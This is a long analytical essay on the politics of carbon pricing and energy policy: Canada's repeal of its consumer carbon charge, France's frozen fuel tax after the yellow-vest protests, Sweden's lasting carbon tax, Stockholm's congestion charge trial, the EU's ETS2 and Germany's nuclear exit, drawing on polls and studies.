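The government's concession probably helped his case as much as the slogan did. On 26 October 2023, Trudeau suspended the charge on home heating oil for three years. About 3% of Canadian households heat with oil, compared with 30% in the Atlantic provinces, where the Liberals held most of the seats. Two weeks later, 68% of Canadians told the Angus Reid Institute that the exemption was mostly a political move, and 65% wanted the same relief for every heating fuel. Saskatchewan soon stopped collecting the charge on natural gas. The government had insisted for four years that most families gained from the policy, so it was hard to explain why some needed an exemption.

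In March 2024 the Conservatives tried and failed to bring down the government over the tax, but by then they had led in Abacus Data's polls for 658 days and were 18 points ahead (*Big Conservative Lead Stablizes as Evaluations of Trudeau Government Performance Drop*, 2024). Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025. None of the candidates to succeed him defended the consumer charge, as Aaron Cosbey, a Canadian environmental economist, pointed out on a Resources for the Future podcast. The winner, Mark Carney, had been the United Nations envoy on climate finance. On his first day as prime minister he set the charge to zero from 1 April 2025, six years after it began.

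Carney's Liberals won the election that month. The repeal had deprived Poilievre of his main theme, but its effect on the result is hard to isolate because Trudeau had also gone and President Trump was threatening Canada with tariffs and annexation. Parliament removed the charge from law almost a year later, when the Government of Canada's *Making Life More Affordable for Canadians Act* (2026) took effect on 12 March 2026. A few administrative provisions stay in force until 2035 so that officials can settle old accounts. The Department of Finance Canada's *Legislation to make life more affordable receives Royal Assent* (2026) credits the change with taking up to 18 cents off a liter of gasoline, but doesn't mention the rebate that accompanied the charge.

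### What Canadians told pollsters

The Angus Reid Institute, a nonprofit that paid for its own polls, asked Canadians whether they supported carbon pricing in their province, meaning the federal program or the province's own. In 2021, 56% did. By November 2023, support had fallen to 45%, according to the institute's *Carbon Tax* (2023). It was still 45% in January 2025, weeks before the Liberals gave up the policy.

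The institute also asked what should happen to the tax. The table adds results from the Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish?* (2024) and *Centre-left support for carbon tax still strong* (2025).

| Preferred future of the tax | November 2023 | March 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish it | 42% | 40% | 45% |
| Lower it | 17% | 11% | 15% |
| Keep it at the current rate | 26% | 27% | 26% |
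| Raise it as planned | 15% | 22% | 15% |

Abolition was the most popular option each time, but it never had a majority. In January 2025, slightly more than half of Canadians would have kept some kind of carbon tax, but only 15% chose the existing policy, which scheduled an increase every April. Freezing the rate in 2023 would have put the government much closer to the middle of public opinion, although it might have been no safer from Poilievre.

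Support was much lower in a poll that mentioned the cost. In March 2021 the polling firm Leger asked people about the planned increase in the carbon price to $170 a tonne, describing it as an extra $20 to fill up a typical vehicle. *Policy Brief Carbon Tax Poll* (2021), published by SecondStreet, a Canadian think tank, reports that 24% were in favor and 68% were against. The $20 figure was reasonable, since $170 a tonne adds about 37 cents to a liter and a tank holds 50 or 60 liters, but the question left out the rebate. In the same year the Angus Reid Institute found 56% support, and the gap between the two polls is almost three times the fall in support that followed. Angus Reid asked about the policy in general and Leger about a steep increase, but a politician could have cited either result as the view of the public.

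Poll results don't always reflect the sponsor's interest. In April 2024, Nanos polled Canadians for two think tanks that often criticize federal energy policy and found that 55% opposed or somewhat opposed the recent carbon price increases, while 32% supported or somewhat supported them (C.D. Howe Institute, 2024). That is milder opposition than the Angus Reid Institute found a month earlier, when 78% wanted something other than the planned increase.

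In a January 2024 poll by Abacus, a commercial pollster, 64% of people who had a view agreed that carbon pricing was "a big reason why prices for many things have risen so much". Only 24% of respondents believed that most people got back at least as much as they paid. Shiell's *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?* (2025) cites these results as evidence of how far public belief had moved from the facts. Another Abacus poll, taken with an election due the following year, showed why a party would want to exploit these mistaken beliefs. Corporate Knights' *How to draw voters in the next election* reported that 37% would definitely back a party that promised to end the federal tax and another 28% might, while about one in five never would.

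### Why the rebate won so few supporters

A rebate can only win people over if they know about it. Four political scientists tested this by surveying the same Canadians five times between February 2019, before the charge began, and May 2020. Only Canada and Switzerland had such a rebate, so almost all earlier evidence came from hypothetical questions, according to the energy newsletter Volts's report on the study.

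In the summer of 2019, just after the first federal rebate payments, 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly said they had received one. They underestimated the amount, guessing an average of $149 in Ontario, where the true figure was $217, and $268 in Saskatchewan, where it was $444. Some people in provinces without the federal rebate also believed they had received it.

Support hardly changed. In Ontario it ended within two points of where it started, and in Saskatchewan it rose five points, to 32%. Party affiliation mattered far more than the rebate. At the end of the study, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario favored carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives, though both groups received the same rebate.

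To test whether informing people would raise support, the researchers showed half of their respondents in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. Those who saw it raised their estimates of the rebate but didn't become more supportive. They became less likely to think that the rebate covered what they paid, and this shift was concentrated among Conservatives. The mock-up may have reminded people of a tax they already disliked.

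Switzerland's rebate had existed for over ten years and was even less well known. Every resident got 5.35 francs a month in 2019 as a discount on health insurance, but 85% of the 1,050 people surveyed did not know about it. Only 12% knew that any of the money went back to the public. Telling people about the rebate did raise support for the existing tax there modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It did not increase support for a higher tax, even one that added just 0.03 francs to a liter of heating oil.

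These experiments tested information about a rebate, which is weaker than a rebate people notice for themselves. In 2019 the Canadian payment was a line on one adult's tax return. From 2022 the government paid it quarterly into bank accounts, and in 2024 it replaced the confusing name "Climate Action Incentive Payment" with "Canada Carbon Rebate". Between November 2023 and March 2024, more people noticed the payment. The share in eligible provinces who said they had received nothing fell from 25% to 17%, and the share who thought they came out ahead rose from 14% to 19%. Support for raising the tax as planned also rose, from 15% to 22%, but by January 2025 it was back to 15%.

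The Angus Reid Institute also found that 79% of those who thought they broke even or gained supported the tax, and that 82% of those who thought they lost opposed it. But people who already disliked the tax could easily have concluded that it must be costing them money, and the experiment with the tax returns suggests that this explains a good part of the correlation. The survey is therefore weaker evidence for better advertising than it appears.

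### Who came out ahead

The skeptics also had some grounds for their doubts about the money. Canada's independent Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that at least 80% of households came out ahead, counting only what they paid and received, but only about 40% did once the estimate included the carbon price's effect on the wider economy. Liberals quoted the 80% and Conservatives the 40%, often from the same report.

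Shiell sets out the difference in an equation, which in simplified notation is:

net cost = p × c − R + L

Here p is the carbon price, c is the household's emissions, R is its rebate, and L is the income it loses because a carbon price makes the economy slightly smaller. The cash estimate, which leaves out L, shows our Ontario family gaining $266. If the carbon price also lowered the family's wages and investment returns by $400 (an invented figure), the family was $134 worse off.

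L is a forgone benefit in the sense used here, since people aren't billed for a raise they never received. It falls most heavily on people with high incomes. For 2026, when the price would have been $110, the budget officer expected the poorest two-fifths of households to gain between $107 and $950 on average, depending on income group and province, even with L included. The richest fifth would have lost up to $3,439. *From Rebate to Rate Cut* (Dahir and Shiell, 2025) uses these figures to calculate the effect of repeal. It combines the loss of the rebate with the income tax cut that the Carney government introduced in July 2025, and finds that the poorest fifth ended up between $289 and $934 a year worse off and the richest fifth at least $1,979 better off.

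Which estimate is right depends on what the carbon price is compared with. The wider estimate compares it with doing nothing about emissions, and leaves out the benefit of reduced climate damage. If the government would otherwise have cut emissions through regulations, those would have reduced incomes too. The officer also corrected an earlier version of the estimate, which had mistakenly included the effects of the industrial price.

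Shiell also criticizes the report for giving results in its main text for 2030–31, at $170 a tonne, when voters were paying $80, and for relying on averages that a few very rich households can distort. He calculates that at the 2024 price, with L included, at least half of households gained in four of the eight provinces. He argues that everyone would have been better off by 2030 than in 2024, but this is weak support for the policy, because incomes were going to grow anyway and the comparison doesn't show that they would have grown as much with the carbon price as without it.

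Broadly speaking, Canada's carbon price and rebates in 2024 left poorer households better off, richer ones worse off, and many in the middle about even. Millions of people therefore stood to lose from repeal. Policy feedback theory predicts that such people will defend a policy, as pensioners defended Social Security, but in Canada they mostly didn't.

### What best explains the repeals

Four explanations are common: the carbon price kept rising, inflation made people resent it, the government explained it badly, and the opposition chose to fight it. British Columbia and Washington State help distinguish between these explanations, because British Columbia kept its carbon tax for almost 17 years and Washington's voters voted against repealing their state's carbon market.

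The rising price only partly explains the loss of support. Support in Canada fell by 11 points between 2021 and November 2023, while the price rose from $40 to $65, which fits the thermostat model. But support held steady when the price rose to $80. Australia's price had barely risen when voters turned on it, and Sweden has kept a far higher one. Canada's schedule did give opponents a fixed date to rally around, since each April brought another increase and more headlines. By 2024, nearly every premier in the affected provinces was asking for a pause.

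The timing supports inflation as an explanation. *What do Canadians really think about climate change?* (Hatch, 2025) reviewed 73 surveys and found that climate change became a lower public priority once inflation became a major concern in 2021, although about two-thirds of Canadians remained worried about the climate. Nanos found a similar change. In 2018, 67% put long-term environmental protection ahead of keeping costs down, and *Nearly half of Canadians think carbon tax is ineffective* (CTV News) later reported a figure of around 52%.

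Tombe and Winter (2024), in *Does Emissions Pricing Hurt Affordability?*, found that the tax had a minimal effect on overall prices. People blamed it for inflation anyway, and a cost that people blame on a policy can end the policy even if they misjudge the amount. But inflation can't fully explain the opposition, because Australia repealed its carbon price when inflation was low, and in Canada support didn't recover when inflation fell back to about 2% in 2024.

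Poor communication, the explanation that supporters of Canada's carbon tax favor, doesn't fully account for its unpopularity. The blogger pmottram, in *Eight communications lessons from Canada’s carbon tax failure*, writes that for years the rebates reached bank accounts without clear labels, while drivers felt the cost at every fill-up. Cosbey thinks people never understood why they still had a reason to cut emissions if they were getting the money back. The government surely did communicate badly, but clear, personal and accurate information didn't increase support in the tax-return experiment, and renaming the rebate produced an improvement that lasted less than a year. Even a perfect rebate campaign would not have addressed the belief, held by 68% of Canadians in March 2024, that the tax didn't reduce emissions effectively.

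The remaining explanation is party strategy, and British Columbia is the best evidence for it. The province introduced a carbon tax in July 2008 at $10 a tonne, during a spike in oil prices, and used the money to cut other taxes. The New Democrats, then in opposition, campaigned against it with much the same slogan that Poilievre would use 14 years later. They lost the 2009 election and later dropped their promise to repeal the tax. The rate rose to $30 by 2012 and stayed there for six years, until the New Democrats, who had taken office in 2017, raised it. For more than a decade, no party with a realistic chance of governing the province wanted to abolish the tax.

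This ended once the dispute over the federal tax spread to British Columbia. A resurgent Conservative Party there promised repeal, and in September 2024 the New Democratic premier, David Eby, said that he too would drop the consumer tax if Ottawa stopped requiring one. The provincial tax ended on 1 April 2025, the same day as the federal charge. As late as 2023, support for carbon pricing had been higher in British Columbia than in most of the country, so long experience seems to have made people more accepting of the tax, but not attached enough to it to make politicians afraid of ending it.

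Party strategy isn't a wholly separate cause. Poilievre attacked the carbon tax because high inflation, the tax's visible cost and its annual increases made it a good target. At the 2021 election, by contrast, the Conservatives had accepted a consumer carbon price, and support was at 56%. Over the following year, the cost of living rose and the Conservatives began blaming the tax for it. The Canadian polls can't show how much each of these changes affected support.

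Voters in Washington State faced similar pressure but chose to keep carbon pricing. They had rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, but the legislature created a carbon market in 2021. The market began in 2023 and raised the price of gasoline. Opponents put repeal on the ballot in November 2024, when discontent over living costs helped Donald Trump win back the presidency. About 62% voted to keep the market.

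Several things worked in the market's favor. The state spends the revenue on buses, ferries, cleaner air and other projects, and voters could read on the ballot that repeal would reduce this funding. Free public transport for young people was one of the programs at risk. Supporters of the market, including some large companies, also vastly outspent the campaign for repeal. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no, which may partly explain why they rejected a carbon price in 2016 and 2018 and rejected repeal in 2024.

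Repeal in Washington would have taken away services that people could name. In Australia it took away almost nothing, because Abbott kept the compensation, and in Canada it took away a payment that many recipients had either not noticed or thought too small. Economists tend to prefer rebates to spending, partly because cash lets people choose what to buy, but services such as bus routes may give more people a reason to defend a carbon price. The evidence from Washington is weak, since it comes from one vote on a market less than two years old.

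### What survives, and whether low visibility protects it

Canada still has a price on industrial emissions. The Canadian Climate Institute estimated in 2024 that industrial pricing accounted for about 80% of the emission cuts from carbon pricing, according to Castanet's *Industrial carbon price a focus Carney's climate strategy consultations*.

The system gives each industry a standard for emissions per tonne of product, and a plant pays only for what it emits above the standard. If the standard allows a plant 900,000 tonnes at its current output and it emits a million, it pays for 100,000 tonnes. At $95 a tonne, that is $9.5 million, or an average of $9.50 for each tonne it emits. The low average helps the plant compete with foreign plants that pay nothing, while each tonne it avoids still saves it $95.

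Households see almost none of this. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Government of Canada launches engagement to strengthen industrial carbon pricing* (2025) cites independent studies that found "virtually no impact on families", and ministers clearly regard this as a selling point. The small effect on families is a reasonable explanation for why Carney could abolish the consumer price and promise to strengthen the industrial one. Poilievre promised in March 2025 to abolish the industrial price as well, and lost, but for the reasons given above the result wasn't a verdict on that price.

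Australia's experience suggests that charging companies instead of households does not reliably prevent a backlash. Its carbon price also applied to a few hundred large companies, but power stations passed the cost on in electricity bills, so Abbott was able to persuade voters that it was a tax on them. An AI halt would also bind companies first, and opponents could try the same argument if services became more expensive or worse. Canada's industrial price is less visible to voters mainly because it is so low on average that companies have little to pass on.

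Low visibility also has a drawback, because voters won't defend a carbon price they don't notice, but companies and provinces watch it closely. In December 2025 Alberta loosened its industrial carbon pricing system, and credits there fell to as little as $17 a tonne, according to Narcity's *Feds didn't push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation*. The federal government could have imposed its own system on the province but negotiated instead. Their agreement of 15 May 2026 sets a lower path for the official price, which Ottawa then adopted for the whole country. Mondaq's *Canada's Carbon Markets In Transition* gives the new prices as $100 a tonne from 2027 to 2029 and $115 in 2030, compared with the $170 reached under the old schedule.

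Supporters of the deal reply that the official price meant little when credits were selling for $17. Alberta has agreed to a minimum price of $60 per credit in 2030, rising to $110 in 2040. Mondaq's *Future Of Canada’s Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement* reports that the two governments will share the cost of guaranteeing the price for some investors. If this works, companies will face a higher price in practice than they do now. Under the agreed schedule, the market price of a credit should reach $130 in 2040.

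## Fuel carbon taxes in France and Sweden: one frozen, one kept

Swedish households have paid a carbon tax on fuel since 1991, and its standard rate is now more than twice what Canadians were paying when their government ended its consumer carbon charge. France has taxed the same goods, mainly gasoline, diesel and heating fuel, since 2014. Mass protests in 2018 stopped the rate from rising, and it hasn't risen since. Neither country sends every household a rebate, so such payments cannot explain why the Swedish tax lasted.

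### France raises its tax, 2014 to 2018

In December 2009 the French Parliament approved a carbon tax of €17 a tonne, with a planned yearly rebate of €46 for adults in areas with urban public transport and €61 for adults elsewhere. The Constitutional Council struck down the tax the same month because the law completely exempted large industrial plants, which broke the principle that everyone shares public burdens equally.

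The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Guide 2026 sur la fiscalité des énergies* (2026), a summary of French energy taxes, describes the next attempt as an "informal" carbon component. The government used a carbon price to calculate how fast existing fuel duties should rise, instead of creating a new tax. This version had no universal rebate.

| Year | Scheduled rate per tonne | Rate charged |
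|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €7.0 | €7.0 |
| 2015 | €14.5 | €14.5 |
| 2016 | €22.0 | €22.0 |
| 2017 | €30.5 | €30.5 |
| 2018 | €44.6 | €44.6 |
| 2019 | €55.0 | €44.6 |
| 2022 | €86.2 | €44.6 |

For the first few years, drivers had little reason to notice the tax. Crude oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about $30 in early 2016, so fuel became cheaper even as the tax rose. By 2018 oil had regained much of that loss. That year the government also raised the tax by €14.1 a tonne, its largest increase yet, and added another 2.6 cents a liter on diesel to narrow the gap with the tax on gasoline.

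Little of the money went back to the people paying. Desquinabo (2025), in a note for the Institut Rousseau, a French think tank, estimates that the carbon component and the diesel increases were adding €10 billion a year to energy taxes by 2017, and €4 billion more in 2018. He finds that only a fifth of the extra revenue from all the energy taxes that have risen since 2013 helped households switch away from fossil fuels, and that most of it paid for tax cuts for companies and better-off households.

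### The yellow vests

Another rise, due on 1 January 2019, would have added about 6.5 cents to a liter of diesel and 3 cents to a liter of gasoline. A petition against fuel prices spread quickly in the autumn of 2018, and on 17 November hundreds of thousands of people began blocking roundabouts and toll booths, wearing the fluorescent vests that French drivers must keep in their cars. They marched in Paris every Saturday, sometimes violently. Their complaints soon widened from fuel to the cost of living and to a government that had just abolished most of the wealth tax.

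On 4 December the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, suspended the January increase for six months. A day later the government cancelled it for all of 2019, and no government since has revived the schedule. In 2026 the duties on most fuels are still at their 2018 levels.

The protesters stopped the increases, but the tax remains at €44.6 a tonne, which costs drivers roughly 10 cents on a liter of gasoline and 12 on a liter of diesel. Prices in general have risen by about a fifth since 2018, so the tax's real value is slowly shrinking.

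### Would a rebate have helped?

The economists Douenne and Fabre tested whether the French would have accepted a carbon tax that returned the money. In February and March 2019, while the protests were still going on, they asked a representative sample of 3,002 people about a further tax of €50 a tonne, with the revenue returned as €110 a year for each adult. They reported the results in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020) and published the final version as *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022).

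A couple would therefore receive €220. If they burned 1,000 liters of diesel a year, the tax would cost them €130 at the pump. It would also raise the price of gas by 13%, so they would come out ahead if their annual gas bill was below about €690.

Douenne and Fabre estimated from official data on household spending that 70% of households would gain. Only 14% of respondents thought their own household would gain, while 64% expected to lose and the rest expected no difference. Just 10% approved of the proposal, and 70% rejected it.

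Douenne and Fabre then told many respondents whether a household with their kind of home, heating and car would gain or lose, and that such predictions were right five times out of six. Among the predicted winners who had expected to lose, only 12% came to believe that they would gain, while 82% of the few predicted losers who had expected to gain accepted the prediction. Respondents reacted in much the same way even when their gains or losses were so large that the prediction was almost certainly right, which suggests that they weren't rejecting it simply because they knew their own finances better than the researchers did.

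Rivers, Woerman and Yassin (2023) reanalyzed this part of the study in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion (2022)*. They confirmed that telling people they would win made them more likely to believe they wouldn't lose. The increase was about 27 percentage points in the published article and somewhat smaller in some of their own estimates. This effect is compatible with the 12%, because it is measured among people close to breaking even and includes those who moved only from "lose" to "no difference". The published effect was under 10 points among supporters of the yellow vests, but Rivers and colleagues urge caution about such comparisons between groups.

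Respondents who did become convinced that they would not lose from the tax were about 50 percentage points more likely to accept it. But most were not convinced, and those whom a survey message could convince were probably friendlier to the tax to begin with.

Douenne and Fabre interpret this partly as motivated reasoning, in which people who disliked the tax looked for reasons to dismiss good news about it. They also say simple distrust may have played a part, and I think a government could do most about that.

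 The French had just watched four years of carbon revenue go mostly elsewhere, and the survey presented the new plan as a government idea.

The timing also made the result look worse. Douenne and Fabre later noted that in surveys before and after the protests, about half of the French accepted a carbon tax increase. Those surveys didn't include a price, and leaving it out usually raises support, so support actually fell less than the drop from half to 10% suggests.

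### Sweden's tax since 1991

In 2018 Sweden's carbon tax was far higher than France's. The OECD report *Taxing Energy Use* gives Sweden's rate that July as SEK 1,150 a tonne, or about €120. The level of a carbon tax therefore doesn't determine whether people block roads over it.

Sweden introduced its carbon tax at SEK 250 a tonne, about €23, as a small part of a major tax reform. The reform cut the top income tax rate from 80% to 50% and the corporate rate from 57% to 30%, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. Parliament lowered the existing energy tax at the same time, so the carbon tax partly replaced it. Paulsson (2026) finds in *Fiscal environmentalism* that leading politicians liked the tax as a way to show action on climate, but the experts who had to design it were highly critical.

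*Sweden’s carbon tax*, from the Government of Sweden, lists a 2026 rate of SEK 1,520 (€138) per tonne for natural gas and coal, about six times the starting rate. Rates for other fuels differ. The French rate also rose about sixfold, but over four years instead of 35. The Swedish government says that raising the tax gradually made the increases politically feasible because households and companies had time to adapt.

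Gradual increases can't be the whole explanation, however. Between 2000 and 2004 the Swedish rate jumped from about SEK 370 to about SEK 910, a larger increase in money terms than the one before the French protests. But the government cut income taxes in those years. It also cut the energy tax on gasoline, so the total duty on a liter rose only slightly. *Government Bill 1990/91:19*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, describes such tax relief as typical of Swedish increases. French drivers got no comparable relief at the pump.

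Swedish industry also had less reason to fight the tax. Companies outside the EU's carbon market paid a reduced rate until 2018, and those inside it pay no carbon tax, though they must hold emission permits. The French tax of 2009 failed in court over a similar exemption.

Swedish governments have been easing the burden on drivers since 2021. They paused the yearly increase in the tax on gasoline and diesel for 2021 and 2022, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act 1990:582 on carbon tax and related regulations*. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up oil prices, a Social Democratic government temporarily cut the energy tax on both fuels to the EU minimum. The right-wing government that took office that autumn cut fuel taxes further. From 2024 it also lowered the amount of biofuel suppliers had to blend in, which made diesel cheaper. The SEK 1,520 rate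 for natural gas and coal is therefore a poor guide to how the burden on drivers has changed.

### Support, inattention or party agreement

Sweden kept its tax despite public discontent over fuel prices. In 2019 more than half a million people, in a country of about ten million, joined a Facebook group called Bensinupproret ("the gasoline uprising") to protest against those prices. Joining a group takes much less effort than occupying a roundabout in November, as French protesters did, but it shows that many drivers disliked what they were paying.

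It also suggests that people noticed the tax. Low visibility probably helped in the early years, when the carbon tax replaced part of the energy tax and drivers saw only one price at the pump. The French tax rose quietly for the same reason while oil was cheap. But low visibility stops protecting a tax when fuel becomes expensive, because drivers look for someone to blame and the government is an obvious candidate.

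Party agreement fits the Swedish timing better. Governments of the left and the center-right both kept the tax and raised it, so for most of the tax's history, drivers who opposed it had no large party to vote for that would abolish it. The revenue goes to the general budget, so repeal would also have left a shortfall there. By the 2022 election, parties on the right were campaigning hard on cheaper fuel, and drivers got relief soon afterward, but the carbon tax remained in law.

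Other differences between Sweden and France could also help explain why Sweden kept its tax. Most Swedish homes had already switched from oil to district heating, electricity or heat pumps, so the carbon tax had become mainly a tax on driving. Swedes also tend to trust their government more. We can't tell from these two countries alone how much party agreement contributed, but British Columbia's carbon tax also lasted while no party with a realistic chance of governing opposed it.

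### Stockholm tries a charge before voting on it

People may also come to accept a charge by living with it. Stockholm's congestion charge is a better test of this than the carbon tax, which never stopped, because the city started the charge, stopped it and then restarted it. Drivers paid each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday, with the highest rate at rush hour.

Annika Billström, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor, had promised not to introduce a congestion charge, but the small Green party demanded one in return for supporting the national government. To save face, she introduced it as a trial, with a referendum only after residents had experienced the charge, according to Harvard's *Congestion Charging in Stockholm* (2020). *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* reports that the argument over this made people more hostile than before.

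The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Traffic across the ring fell by 22%, then nearly returned to its old level when the trial ended. Residents therefore saw the city with and without the charge before they voted that September.

| Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the trial | Residents who said they would probably or most likely vote yes | 34% |
| During the trial | Opinion polls | Shift from a large majority against to a small majority for |
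| September 2006 | Votes in the city's referendum | 53% yes |
| By 2014 | Public support | More than two-thirds |

The first and third figures come from TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, an interview with Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher whom it calls the scheme's architect. The others come from Eliasson (2008), *Lessons from the Stockholm congestion charging trial*, and Eliasson (2014), *The Stockholm congestion charges*. Eliasson was not a neutral observer, but the referendum result doesn't depend on his judgment.

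The referendum was less clear-cut than the 53% result makes it look. About half of the neighboring municipalities held their own votes, and a majority of all the votes combined were against the charge. *The Stockholm congestion charging system* points out that this total is skewed, because most of the municipalities where polls showed more support didn't hold a vote.

Eliasson says opinion changed partly because people quickly saw the benefits and found the charge less bad than they had feared. He has also argued that people tend to favor whatever arrangement already exists. He told Corporate Knights that before the trial, opponents had tied the charge to wider resentments about taxes, personal freedom and national interference in local matters. Those associations presumably weakened once people were paying a small fee on the way to work.

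Other cities fit the pattern. T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, says opposition in London largely disappeared once the congestion charge was working, while Edinburgh voted before trying its charge and clearly rejected it. T&E's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* concludes that a trial can change public perceptions.

Drivers in Stockholm, however, saw the benefit within days. Hårsman and Quigley (2010), in *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*, compared votes across the city with how much time and money commuters gained or lost. They found that the time people saved mattered, as did political ideology. Neither a carbon tax nor a trial of an AI halt would offer such a quick benefit.

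The objection is strong for the first months but weaker for the later period. Drivers had already discovered the shorter queues during the trial, yet support still rose from 53% in 2006 to more than two-thirds. Something else must have helped, plausibly the political parties. A center-right government won the national election held on the same day as the referendum, then brought the charge back in August 2007 and assigned the revenue to new roads, which gave former opponents a reason to keep it. Eliasson reports that by 2014 all the political parties supported the charge.

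A policy with a distant benefit could still win that kind of agreement, but it has to last long enough for its opponents to adopt it. Stockholm's congestion charge might not have lasted that long if traffic had not fallen.

### The European Union's price on heating and road fuel

The European Union now plans to put a carbon price on these fuels in every member state. Under a second emissions trading system, ETS2, fuel suppliers will have to buy a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide their products release, and they will probably pass on much of the cost. The EU adopted the plan in 2023 and meant to start charging in 2027. Governments later delayed it to 2028 as part of a deal on the EU's 2040 climate target, because they feared higher energy bills would hurt poorer households most.

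The EU has tried to soften the effect in advance. A Social Climate Fund should raise at least €86.7 billion between 2026 and 2032 to help vulnerable households. In October 2026 ministers also approved doubling the number of extra permits the EU can release when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 money, from 20 million to 40 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*. The extra permits should hold the price down, but it could still rise above €45.

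These concessions did not end the opposition. Fuel prices had risen again because of the Iran war, and at a summit on 15 and 16 October, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia pressed for a delay until 2030. EU leaders kept the 2028 date but asked the European Commission for a new assessment of the system's effects. UA.News' *EU summit conclusions provide for reassessment of ETS2* cites a Polish report that this request allows further discussion of a delay.

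Countries that already charge for carbon have become some of the plan's main defenders. In November the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, urged the Commission to reject further changes. Germany has had a carbon price on these fuels since 2021, while many other members have none. Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026) cites Der Spiegel's view that he was less worried about the climate than about German companies competing with companies that pay no carbon price.

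Germany was also one of eight countries, along with Sweden, whose climate ministers wrote to the Commission on 23 November. They warned that more delay would prolong dependence on imported fossil fuels and put investment in clean technology at risk (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026). Most of the eight already tax the carbon in road fuel. This looks like policy feedback among governments, since a country that already charges its own drivers has an interest in its neighbors doing the same.

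If European drivers respond as Stockholm's did, opposition will be strongest just before the charge begins, so each postponement prolongs the period in which people can only imagine the cost. But starting on time wouldn't bring them the quick benefit that Stockholm's drivers got, and if fuel is already expensive, the charge could meet the kind of opposition seen in France. In late November the four governments wrote to the Commission's president, repeating their request to delay the start until 2030. The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026) reported no public reply as of 3 December, and the official start was still 1 January 2028.

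## Germany's exit from nuclear power

In 2000 the German government agreed with the power companies to close the country's nuclear reactors, and the last three shut down in April 2023. Most Germans approved of the exit for much of that time, but by the end most told pollsters it was wrong. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, also regrets it but says he can't reverse it. Restoring a dismantled reactor would take longer than ending Canada's consumer carbon charge, which a prime minister could do in a day.

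### From the first agreement to the last closure

From 1961 onward, 37 reactors ran in Germany and supplied up to 30% of its electricity (DW, *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says*, 2026). Hundreds of thousands marched against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s (DW, *Atomausstieg trotz Energiekrise*, 2023). The Green party grew out of this movement and entered the federal government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The nuclear exit agreed in 2000 became law in 2002.

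The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could produce before it had to close. Companies could move part of an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. The phase-out was also easy to loosen. The anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt warned its supporters that a government could keep the reactors running longer just by raising the numbers in an annex to the law.

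Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and Free Democrats extended the reactors' output allowances in 2010. The seven oldest reactors got eight more years and the other ten got 14, so the last one would not close before 2036, according to Strahlentelex (2010), a newsletter on radiation. *Atomkraft im Energiekonzept der Bundesregierung* (2010), a paper by critics for a Bundestag committee, argues that the reactors would run much longer than that, because the government had again limited their output rather than their years of operation.

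Merkel extended the reactors' operating lives while the exit was still popular. In 2010 ARD-DeutschlandTrend, a regular poll for the public broadcaster ARD, found conservative voters split 49% to 49% on the exit, and only Free Democrat voters had a majority against it, at 54% (BayernSPD, 2010, a publication of the opposition Social Democrats). That November, 61% of Germans said they wanted to use renewable energy in the next ten years even if it cost more, and 8% preferred cheap nuclear power (Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen, *Kein Strom aus Atom*, 2010). People don't always pay what they tell pollsters they would pay, but there was no public demand for the extension.

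After an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan on 11 March 2011, Merkel's government reversed its nuclear policy within a week, according to *Der Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie* (Haunss, Dietz and Nullmeier, 2013). Eight reactors went offline almost at once. A safety commission did not object to keeping the plants running, but a 17-member ethics commission recommended closing them all within the decade. In June, 85% of the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted to close them by 2022, according to *Majority of Germans want return to nuclear power, survey says* (Brussels Signal, 2025). Renn, who had sat on the ethics commission, wrote in *Wissen und Moral* (2011) that every party in parliament and most of the public now agreed on the exit.

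Only three reactors were still running when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and gas prices soared. A DeutschlandTrend poll soon found that 53% favored suspending the exit (Yerepouni News' *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions* (2022)). In the August poll, 15% wanted to close the last plants at the end of the year as planned, 41% wanted to delay the closure by a few months, and 41% wanted to use nuclear energy in the long term (World Nuclear News' *Wide public support for keeping German reactors online, say polls*). Even among Green supporters, 61% favored a short delay.

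That October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended a quarrel in his coalition by ordering the three reactors to run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past the deadline. Just before they closed, a YouGov survey found that 26% supported the closure, 32% wanted the plants to run for a limited time and 33% wanted them to run indefinitely. Kyllmann (2023), in *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants*, accurately reported that two-thirds opposed closing them at that point. But many of these opponents wanted to postpone the exit rather than abandon it. In total, 58% chose an answer under which the plants would eventually close, compared with 56% the previous August.

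### Nine in ten in 2011, 55% for a return in 2025

The Bertelsmann Foundation's *The Nuclear Option* states that nine out of ten Germans supported a phase-out in 2011 and that, in 2025, 55% wanted nuclear energy back. The two figures don't measure the same thing, so they don't establish what looks like one of the largest reversals of opinion on record.

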